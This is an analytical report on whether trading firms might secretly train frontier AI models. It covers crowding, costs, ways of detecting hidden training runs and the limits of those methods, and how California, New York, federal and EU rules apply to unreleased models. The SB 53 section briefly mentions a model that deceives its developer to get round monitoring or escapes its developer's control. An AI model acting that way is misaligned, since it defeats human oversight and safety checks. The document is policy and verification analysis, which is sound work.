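Traders compete for the same profits, so a better model that every firm can rent may not raise anyone's profits for long. It may also lead rivals into the same trades, a problem known as crowding. Davies (2026), in *The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job*, explains that firms that apply similar mathematics to the same data end up with similar portfolios. When something goes wrong, they all try to sell at once, find too few buyers and lose more than they expected. A firm with its own model might avoid some of this crowding.

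But a general model learns mostly from public text, which is much the same whoever trains on it. Dan Morillo, who used to run equity research at the hedge fund Citadel, told Bloomberg in 2024 that "AI gives you the consensus", while traders make money from the differences. Taylor thinks the text contains few or no good examples of trading research and an enormous number of awful ones. A private model trained on the same text would have the same weakness.

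A firm's own records are a better way to make its model different. Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management told Hedgeweek that Jupiter has collected data live for 20 years, including data nobody could buy on what its trades cost. Data like these could make a model more useful to Jupiter than to anyone else. But Jupiter could fine-tune an open-weight model on them, as Bridgewater did with its experts' judgements, without paying for pre-training.

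Some large funds seem content to rent models even for sensitive research. Giuseppe Paleologo, the head of quantitative research at the hedge fund Balyasny, has been using two of OpenAI's models to study crowding.

### Secrecy and loss of access

A trader's questions to a rented model can reveal what the firm is working on. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise in their standard business terms not to train on customers' content by default, and there is no public evidence that any of them has broken this promise. But the terms can change. OpenAI trained its 2022 InstructGPT models partly on customers' prompts, and only stopped training on such data by default in March 2023. In 2026 Anthropic began to require customers of its most capable models to let it keep and review some of their data, even if they used the models through a cloud provider.

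Jane Street will pay for secrecy in other parts of its business. In August it was replacing public debt with private loans, and accepted markedly higher borrowing costs so that it could disclose less, according to 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！* But it doesn't need to train a model to keep its questions secret. It can run an open-weight one on its own machines, although that model will be a few months old.

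Suppliers can also cut customers off. The start-up Windsurf sold a programming assistant that relied heavily on Claude. In mid-2025, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also promoting its own programming tool, Claude Code, to the same customers.

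A trading firm is in less danger of this because it doesn't compete with Anthropic for customers, but its supplier may one day enter its business. Governments can also interrupt access, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. Still, the likely loss is small compared with the cost of building a model. If Jane Street lost its best rented model and earned 10 per cent less for a month while it switched to another, it would lose about $330 million. An $11 billion programme would cost about 33 times as much. Contracts with several suppliers and a downloaded model in reserve would protect the firm for much less money.

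Defence users have no trading revenue to increase. For them, a programme of $11 billion to $26 billion would mainly buy control over how the armed forces use the model, and it would take roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the Pentagon's annual budget. The Pentagon has so far got this control more cheaply by turning to suppliers that would accept its terms when Anthropic would not.

Governments without a leading developer of their own have more reason to worry, since the US government can cut off their access to American models. In mid-2026 France, Germany, Spain and Britain all took steps to depend less on American technology suppliers. They too can start from an open-weight model, so wanting independence does not by itself justify the cost of training a frontier model.

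### General models and market prediction

Even a much better general model might add little to trading, because a trader's competitors respond to whatever works. In *Elite quant finance students are on $800k*, Alex Davies of Jump Trading contrasts this with translation, where nobody changes the language to make the next translation harder after a model produces a perfect one. A model that predicts prices must keep learning from new trades, and a firm may do better to use its chips for that than for a general model.

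General models could help more with slower trading, and Sen reports that strategies holding positions for several minutes to days boosted Jane Street's results in the first quarter of 2026. A general model could also help write software and design experiments. But a rented model can do all these jobs, so a private one would have to do them better.

People in the industry disagree about how much of the technology a fund needs to own. In Hedgeweek's *The blurring lines between hedge funds and AI labs*, Richard Craib, whose hedge fund Numerai runs its own language models, argues that a fund without the ability to build one will be "severely hamstrung". He thinks the advantage comes from "almost becoming an AI lab yourself". Joe O'Donnell, whose company Canary Data sells AI tools to investors, doubts that many funds can build a model that makes a material difference to their performance, though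 both men are defending the approach their own businesses depend on.

The sums involved suggest that most funds are not planning to train frontier models. Millennium, one of the largest hedge funds, was looking to set up AI research laboratories at a likely cost of $100 million a year. If spent entirely on chips at $3 an hour, a year's budget would buy 33 million chip-hours, about a seventh of what it takes to train a model at the mid-2025 frontier. The money would achieve much more if spent on fine-tuning and specialised models.

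### Buying a share of a developer

Jane Street has already profited from frontier AI for far less than a training run costs, by buying nearly $100 million of Anthropic shares in 2024. Had it kept all the shares, they would be worth about $2.8 billion at Anthropic's public offering price of $83 in November 2026, or 28 times what it paid. That profit would cover one final training run at the present frontier. 桦林舞王 calculated a fiftyfold gain, which is too high because it compares Anthropic's total value at two dates and ignores the new shares issued in between, which reduced the part of the company each existing share represented.

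The full holding is larger. 桦林舞王 puts Jane Street's private AI investments at about $20 billion in June, with Anthropic as the main one. In the third quarter of 2025, private investments added about $830 million to trading revenue, the vast majority of it from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). A better trading model would not have increased these gains, so the break-even is somewhat higher than the table shows.

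The shares also work as a hedge. If better public models help Jane Street's rivals and reduce its trading profits, Anthropic will probably be worth more.

This return was unusual. Jane Street bought from a bankrupt seller when Anthropic was worth less than $20 billion. Dina reports that Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week of public trading, and another 28-fold rise would take that to about $45 trillion. Other AI investments have gone badly. Part of Jane Street's loss in July came from its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on AI companies and had to sell most of its shares when their prices fell. Shareholders also get no better model than other customers, so shares can't replace a private model for a firm that wants to know something its rivals don't.

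### Researchers who want to publish

A secret project would put off scientists who want recognition, and trading firms already compete for them by paying for research that can be made public. Hedgeweek reports that G-Research, a British trading firm, has funded 36 researchers through a European network of AI laboratories and supports 43 doctoral students at eight British universities. G-Research, Qube and CFM offer the people they sponsor "complete academic freedom" and do not expect the research to be useful in finance. Davies thinks the firms are partly trying to persuade students that they could join a trading firm and still belong to the research community.

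Some firms also publish engineering work and general methods, which attract recruits, but withhold the data and trading signals that make money. Bridgewater withheld its experts' labels, and High-Flyer withheld the models it trades with. XTX released the code for TernFS, the system that stores its data, in 2025. Jane Street has run public contests to forecast real market data, but disguised what each measurement stood for.

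This lets a firm gain a reputation for openness without revealing its main work, so the pressure to publish is probably too weak to stop a secret project. The leading AI developers have also become less attractive to people who want to publish, since they now disclose much less. Iain Dunning, the head of AI at Hudson River Trading, which competes with AI laboratories for staff, said in June that the laboratories had become less of a threat in recruitment because they had "become big tech", according to McMurray's *A junior partner at electronic trading firm G-Research left*.

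### What would show that the balance has tipped

At 2026 prices the case for training a private model is weak, mainly because a firm can rent one about as good or download one a few months older. The case would be much stronger if either option got worse. A trading firm could gain a lead of a year or more by training its own model if the leading developers kept their best models to themselves or sold them only to approved customers in other fields. The same would be true if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max is a small step in that direction, though Moonshot still releases its weights.

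A firm's spending would be more direct evidence that it was training a general model. Jane Street's contract with Crusoe averages $2.6 billion a year, and a frontier programme would need at least four times as much. Because a firm could also use the chips to predict prices, its purchases of training material would be stronger evidence. Companies such as Surge and Mercor sell AI developers programming tasks, expert-written questions and standards for grading the answers. A firm that only wanted to predict prices would have little use for these in bulk, and one fine-tuning an open-weight model for its own work would need mostly finance material. A trading firm that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on tasks in law, medicine and general programming would almost certainly be training a general model.

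## Whether an undisclosed training run could be noticed

To uncover a secret frontier model, an observer would first have to find a data centre, or a rented part of one, big enough to train it, and then establish that the chips there were training a large model and not doing other work. Finding out what the finished model could do would be harder still. Nearly all the public evidence is about buildings and chips.

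### Finding the data centre

Few buildings have enough electricity for frontier training. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts.

Epoch AI keeps a public database of the largest AI sites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American data centres in November 2025, with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44 per cent. The estimate for 3 December is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

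Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that most leads on these data centres come from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. The researchers find some by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. When they read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

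From above, a data centre resembles a warehouse, except that it usually has cooling equipment around it or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The size and number of the cooling fans indicate how much heat the building gives off, and therefore how much power it uses. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Diesel backup generators pollute, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may include the number of generators, the building plans and the owner's name.

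Epoch AI finds that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, but it has made larger mistakes. It once confused two kinds of cooling equipment and calculated that a Microsoft building in Wisconsin used 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for its size.

Satellites can't see the chips, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from the owner's recent purchases. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that this made satellite images a limited guide to computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts the point about chips but defends the images as a check on companies' claims. Its case studies in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis found inconsistencies between official announcements and the activity visible on the ground.

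The compute missing from Epoch AI's database is not necessarily secret. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing. A trading firm's site could fall in that range, because 40,000 GB200s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, would need only about 84 megawatts before cooling. A site that could train a model at the mid-2025 frontier might therefore be absent simply because Epoch had not yet catalogued it.

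A more determined search could find smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how well governments could enforce an international agreement on AI, concludes that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis, in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP and almost ten years to perform 10^27, so anyone training a frontier model in their own data centre would need one well above the threshold.

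These estimates assume the owner is not trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity companies have another kind of evidence, because a data centre uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and US officials have identified 137 of them, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. An electricity company may know what its customer does, but it can't tell a data centre from a cryptocurrency mine by the meter reading alone.

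### Following the chips

Observers can also use chip sales to work out where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, because it is ten times the 100,000 chips that could train a model at the mid-2025 frontier, and the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners.

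Sales records are also wrong about where some chips end up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so even a large illegal trade left considerable evidence. But investigators had a reason to look for it because the exports were a crime, and they would not have that reason to investigate a trading firm that buys chips legally.

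Even a complete list of owners would not show who uses the chips. Chips that Jane Street rents from CoreWeave, for example, count as CoreWeave's. Epoch AI says it sometimes can't tell who is using a data centre, or how much of it they are using, even when it knows everything else about the site, because rental agreements are often secret.

### How much a government could hide

The best-known estimates for a covert AI project come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In July 2026 it published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to let each other monitor their AI development. The group estimated with 80 per cent confidence that, if China started diverting chips a year before such a deal, it could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute out of it "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". A reader quotes this estimate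 in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly says that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

A small percentage can still be a lot of chips. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 0.1 per cent is 20,000 and 1.4 per cent is 280,000. A run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of the largest in spring 2026, would take slightly more than 280,000 chips to finish in 100 days. The leaders will be doing larger runs by the time any such deal exists, so a covert project of this size would probably be well behind them.

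The group has "substantial uncertainty" about the analysis, and its members' intuitions differed as they wrote it. The estimate is also of limited use for trading firms, because it concerns a state that has a year to prepare and faces an opponent with intelligence agencies, inspectors and access to customer records. A trading firm has far fewer means of hiding a project, but nobody is currently searching for one with anything like that effort. The estimate is also an amount of compute that might escape detection, not the probability that someone would notice a particular training run.

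### Telling training from other work

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether its chips are training a model, running an existing one or doing something else. The most promising ways to tell require on-site measurements.

Chips that train a large model together repeatedly pause to exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall in step. Answering users' questions produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect this kind of training even when the operator has declared that the site only runs finished models. Attempts to disguise the training usually failed and were expensive. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used routine readings from the chips themselves to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine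 types of chip, though its program was less accurate on unfamiliar, deliberately disguised work.

Both methods need access to the data centre, which an owner doesn't have to give to journalists or researchers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would be to install monitoring hardware in each data centre and build another data centre, which both sides had checked, to analyse the results without exposing private information.

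A meter that detects training could not show whether a trading firm was training a general model or a price predictor, because both take many chips working together. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could estimate the FLOP, and so roughly how capable a general model trained with that much compute might be. To learn whether the model was general, the inspector would need to see the training data, test the model or talk to someone who had worked on it.

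### What has come out about trading firms

Trading firms are a useful test case because they have no duty to announce the compute they buy. A surprising amount of information about these purchases has still become public, through several routes.

| What became public | How |
|---|---|
| Jane Street's contract with CoreWeave | A press release that Jane Street asked for |
| Jane Street's contract with Crusoe | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |
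| Jane Street's 15-year lease in Oklahoma | A Bloomberg report on bonds that the lease supports |
| DRW's contract with QumulusAI | An announcement on the supplier's website for investors |
| Millennium's two data centres in New Jersey | Millennium's own job advertisements |
| Hudson River Trading's data centre in Norway | A Bloomberg report |

The suppliers and lenders in these deals often have reasons to talk about them that the trading firm lacks. DRW, a Chicago trading firm, doesn't disclose how many AI chips it has, but QumulusAI told investors in August 2026 that it would provide DRW with a dedicated cluster of Nvidia's B300 chips. Lenders who accept a lease or a cloud contract as collateral will also want to know who the customer is. The CoreWeave contract became public in the month the two companies signed it, while the Crusoe contract became public only after it had become collateral.

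McMurray relays Bloomberg's report of October 2026 that Hudson River Trading has built a data centre in caverns inside a Norwegian mountain, cooled by water from a nearby fjord. Satellites would be little help in estimating how many chips are inside a mountain, but reporters still learned of the site. They did not establish what the firm trains there.

Recruitment reveals plans as well as existing sites. Butcher found that Millennium had hired a global head of data centres from Citadel, that Point72 had hired a data-centre programme manager from Morgan Stanley, and that Jump Trading had hired three data-centre engineers in a month. Millennium and Citadel declined to comment, and Point72 did not respond. These hires suggest that the funds want more computing power, but they do not show what the power is for, because managing cooling and electricity is the same job whatever the chips are calculating.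 Advertisements for people to prepare general training text or write programming exercises would be more informative. Epoch AI archives OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings every day, and somebody could do the same for trading firms.

Company accounts are little help in detecting a training run in the United States, because private firms generally don't have to publish them. Even a firm that disclosed its total spending on computing would not have to say how much went to language models and how much to price prediction.

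The cases in the table may also make deals look easier to notice than they are, because the table includes only those that became public. Nobody knows how many contracts both sides have kept quiet. The known cases do show that a multi-billion-dollar purchase involves many people outside the firm, any of whom may reveal it. Far fewer people, nearly all of them employees, know the type of model, and for none of these firms has it become publicly known with any certainty.

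### Leaks and intelligence

Leaks reveal more about government activity than satellite images do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reports that current and former officials disclosed the White House's approval of a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for American intelligence agencies. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion for the servers and networks in a gigawatt data centre, the money would pay for about 350 megawatts of equipment. If that were all GB200s, it would have the computing power of about 400,000 H100s, more than enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

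The officials said the chips were necessary for using the full capabilities of the latest AI models, which suggests that the agencies mainly want to run models made by others. They would presumably share the chips among themselves. But the purchase would give them enough hardware to train a frontier model, and outsiders would be unlikely to be able to tell from the buildings if they switched to training one.

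Governments can find out more about each other than the public can. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and formal interviews as ways to learn of a secret project, and considers them highly feasible within a year. It also suggests monitoring the communications of AI developers, data centres and chipmakers. People can reveal a project's purpose and test results, which photographs of a building cannot, but they can also be mistaken or have their own motives. An agency that learns of a foreign project will usually keep the discovery secret, so several governments could know about a training run without the public knowing.

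### What investment advisers tell the regulator

US firms that manage other people's money file descriptions of their business with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu used a language model to classify more than 116,000 of these filings from 2012 to 2024. The categories ranged from "AI-Autonomous", where AI directly drives investment decisions, to "AI Risk Disclosure", where the firm mentions AI only in a warning about risks. They also measured the firms' hiring for AI jobs and studied descriptions of 7,896 US hedge funds. They called a fund AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for making predictions and trading signals.

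*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that AI-driven funds made up about 2.7 per cent of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024. Before 2017 they earned roughly half a percentage point a month more than other funds. In later years the difference was indistinguishable from zero, and funds that had adopted AI early lost their advantage too. The returns of AI-driven funds were also less correlated with one another than those of other funds, averaging 0.021 against 0.124, so the funds do not seem to have crowded into the same trades.

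The study is good evidence of how many funds tell investors that AI guides their trading, but not of what that AI can do. A fund with a simple statistical model on one server might describe itself in the same words as a fund with thousands of chips. The summary includes no data on chips, model size or test performance. A fund that uses AI but describes its strategy vaguely would not count as AI-driven.

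The filings also miss proprietary trading firms, which matter most here. These firms have no clients, so they generally don't have to file as investment advisers. Jane Street, one such firm, has reportedly committed more to Crusoe for computing time than the $12 billion that all the AI-driven funds managed.

### Reports from cloud providers

Cloud providers are better placed than any other outsider to notice a trading firm's large training run, because they know who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long.

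Several proposals would make providers share some of this knowledge. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that the US government require providers to verify the identity of customers who use enough compute for frontier training, much as banks check their customers, and to report high-risk ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight plans for international agreements, of which two include identity checks by providers and five include reports on how much compute is in use. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have made American providers identify foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would not have covered an American trading firm. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement a year later.

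A duty to report raises privacy concerns, because it might become a duty for cloud companies to inspect their customers' confidential code and data. Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that inspection is unnecessary, because providers mostly already have information that can show whether the work is large-scale training and how much compute it has used, such as how heavily a customer uses the chips and the links between them. Research on power meters and chip readings supports the claim that large-scale training can be recognised this way, at least when nobody is trying to mislead the observer.

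Commercial secrecy is harder to protect. A rival could learn something about a trading firm's plans from the size and timing of a training run, even if the report contained no code. Supporters can answer that the report would go to a regulator, not the public, and that large hedge fund advisers already send the SEC confidential reports on their borrowing and investments. But governments leak, as the $9 billion request shows, and a regulator's file on every large training run would attract spies. A high threshold would limit the damage by keeping most customers out of the file.

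A threshold based on compute would also cover large models that predict prices, which may pose none of the risks the regulator is worried about. The regulator would learn from the provider's report only which organisation to question. Somebody would then need the power to make that organisation say what the model was for, and perhaps to test the model.

Reports from cloud providers would not cover training that organisations do on their own chips. XTX and Jump own chips, and intelligence agencies could run theirs at classified sites. To learn about such training, a government would have to require the chips' owner or the model's developer to report it.

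## What the law requires of models that are never released

California and the European Union require some AI developers to report on their models, and New York will from January 2027. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for companies that sell AI. An organisation that never releases its model has to follow only the parts that don't depend on release.

A hypothetical trading firm has several billion dollars in annual revenue and offices in San Francisco, New York and Amsterdam. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, uses it only in its own business and tells nobody. At 40 per cent utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, the run occupies about 87,000 H100-class chips for 100 days and costs about $625 million. The model might be a general language model or a price predictor that takes in trades, orders and news and produces only forecasts.

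### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. Whether the law applies to a developer depends on four definitions:

- A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It must meet all three conditions.
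- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- A frontier developer has trained a frontier model or has started to.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

None of the four mentions release. The firm becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts training the language model. Giving the project to a small subsidiary wouldn't change this, because affiliates' revenue counts too.

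The price predictor can produce only forecasts, so it isn't a foundation model, however much compute the firm uses. SB 53 requires nothing of the firm in that case. A mixed model would be harder to classify. A firm might train a language model on news, company reports and market data, then argue that it had designed the model for trading rather than general output. That argument would be weak if the model could also write software and answer questions about chemistry.

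SB 53 also doesn't cover a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model, unless the firm itself uses more than 10^26 operations. The law therefore doesn't apply to the cheaper approach Bridgewater took when it fine-tuned Qwen.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but letting an outsider test the model doesn't count as deployment. The imagined firm never deploys its model, so it never has to publish this report.

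Large frontier developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", even if they never release a model. The framework must explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They may remove trade secrets from the published version. A firm could therefore lawfully conceal most of what its language model can do, but not that it is a frontier developer.

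The firm must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries stay confidential. This duty is limited because the firm has nothing to summarise unless it carries out assessments, and it must do so only as far as the framework it writes for itself requires.

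SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. Falls in share values don't count as property damage, so investors' losses would be excluded if the firm's model caused a stock-market crash, although this is one of the likelier ways for a trading model to do harm.

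All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. One such incident is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This can happen with a model that is used only inside the firm. Theft of the weights counts only if somebody is injured or killed as a result, so a firm might not have to report that a foreign intelligence agency had copied its model.

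The penalties are small for a firm of this size. The state attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million per violation. If the firm published no framework and withheld four quarterly summaries, and a court treated each as one violation, the firm would owe at most $5 million, or 0.8 per cent of the cost of the training run.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but only those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A trading firm may have no such employees, though California's general whistleblower law still protects staff in other jobs.

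SB 53 doesn't specify how closely a developer must be connected to California for the law to apply. The imagined firm has an office there, but a firm with no staff, computers or business in the state could argue that it isn't covered.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced much of it with California's wording. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are nearly identical to those in SB 53, so the act will cover the language model but not the price predictor.

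New York's law is clearer about geography. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it covers a frontier model if any part of the model's development, deployment or operation takes place in the state. That would include a model that a firm's New York engineers help to develop, even if the chips are in Texas. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law more loosely as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. On that reading, the law might not cover an internal model.

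Unlike California's law, the act also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, certain owners and contacts for government inquiries, and the company must renew it every two years. Davis Wright Tremaine says the department will publish a list of the developers that have filed. If the imagined firm obeyed the law, its name would appear on that list, and its rivals would know it was working on a general model.

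| Duty | California | New York, from January 2027 | Depends on release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on each model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to | No |
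| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | No |
| Disclosure statement | None | Large developers | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | |

Failing to file the disclosure statement can cost another $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. For other violations, the original act set penalties ten times as high as the amended act does, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

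New York's regulator can also make new rules without returning to the legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that these may include further reporting requirements. The regulator could, for example, ask developers how they use models they have never released.

### Attempts to override the states

The state laws may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws likely targets. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

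Members of Congress have drafted bills that would do so. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Senate bill would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

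If Congress replaced the state rules with a federal law that regulated only the release of models, the imagined firm would no longer have any clear duty in the United States to report on its language model.

### What the federal government can require

Between October 2023 and January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered internal models. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general models. These reports had to cover training plans, protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. Until the department wrote its own definitions, the threshold was 10^26 operations, regardless of a company's revenue or whether it released the model. The imagined firm would have had to report the language model before training finished.

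It was less clear whether the price predictor had to be reported. The interim threshold applied to "any model" of that size, but the reporting duty was for general models that could threaten security. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, whatever they were training. That is about 100,000 H100s, slightly more than the imagined firm needs.

The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finished them. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that President Trump, who had called the requirement to share test results one of Biden's most "radical practices", rescinded the order within hours of taking office.

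The administration returned to the subject in June 2026, when it ordered agencies to create a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the models' planned release to other trusted partners.

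The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The imagined firm could choose whether to ask the government to test its language model. Since it doesn't plan to release the model to anyone, the 30-day period would never begin.

The administration reportedly finished the scheme in early August but has kept the details secret. In October it was still unclear which models the scheme covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026, Lawfare).

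Export controls are a stronger tool. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) and the Brennan Center (2026) both describe the directive as a halt to foreign use, but it ended all public access to the models until July. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a wider launch on about 8 July.

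Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which argues that these steps amount to licensing without clear authority from Congress. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

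The government could in principle also use export controls against a private model if the imagined firm copied the weights to Amsterdam or let staff there use the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export many closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Without such a general rule, the Commerce Department would need to single out the firm's model, which it could do only if it knew the model existed.

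### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The imagined language model used 30 times that much. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

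Under the EU's AI Act, a developer becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only by placing it on the EU market, which Article 3 defines as first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Training a model in the EU doesn't count as supplying it, and Article 2 exempts research and development done before the model is placed on the market. Going by these articles alone, a firm that supplies its model to nobody has no duty to notify the Commission.

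The position changes if the firm builds the model into software that its Amsterdam traders use. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, such as a finished assistant with a chat window. A company can put a system "into service" for its own use, without selling it. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

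The same recital makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A proprietary trader that trades only its own money could rely on this. A hedge fund would find it harder because it invests for clients, and so might a market maker, which offers prices to other traders. However, the recital also states that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Read literally, that removes the exception for any model above the threshold.

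Recitals help courts to interpret a law but can't create duties that its articles don't contain. The Commission would therefore have an argument against the imagined firm but might not win. The firm could be fined much more than in California, since the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue, 3 per cent would be about $1.2 billion.

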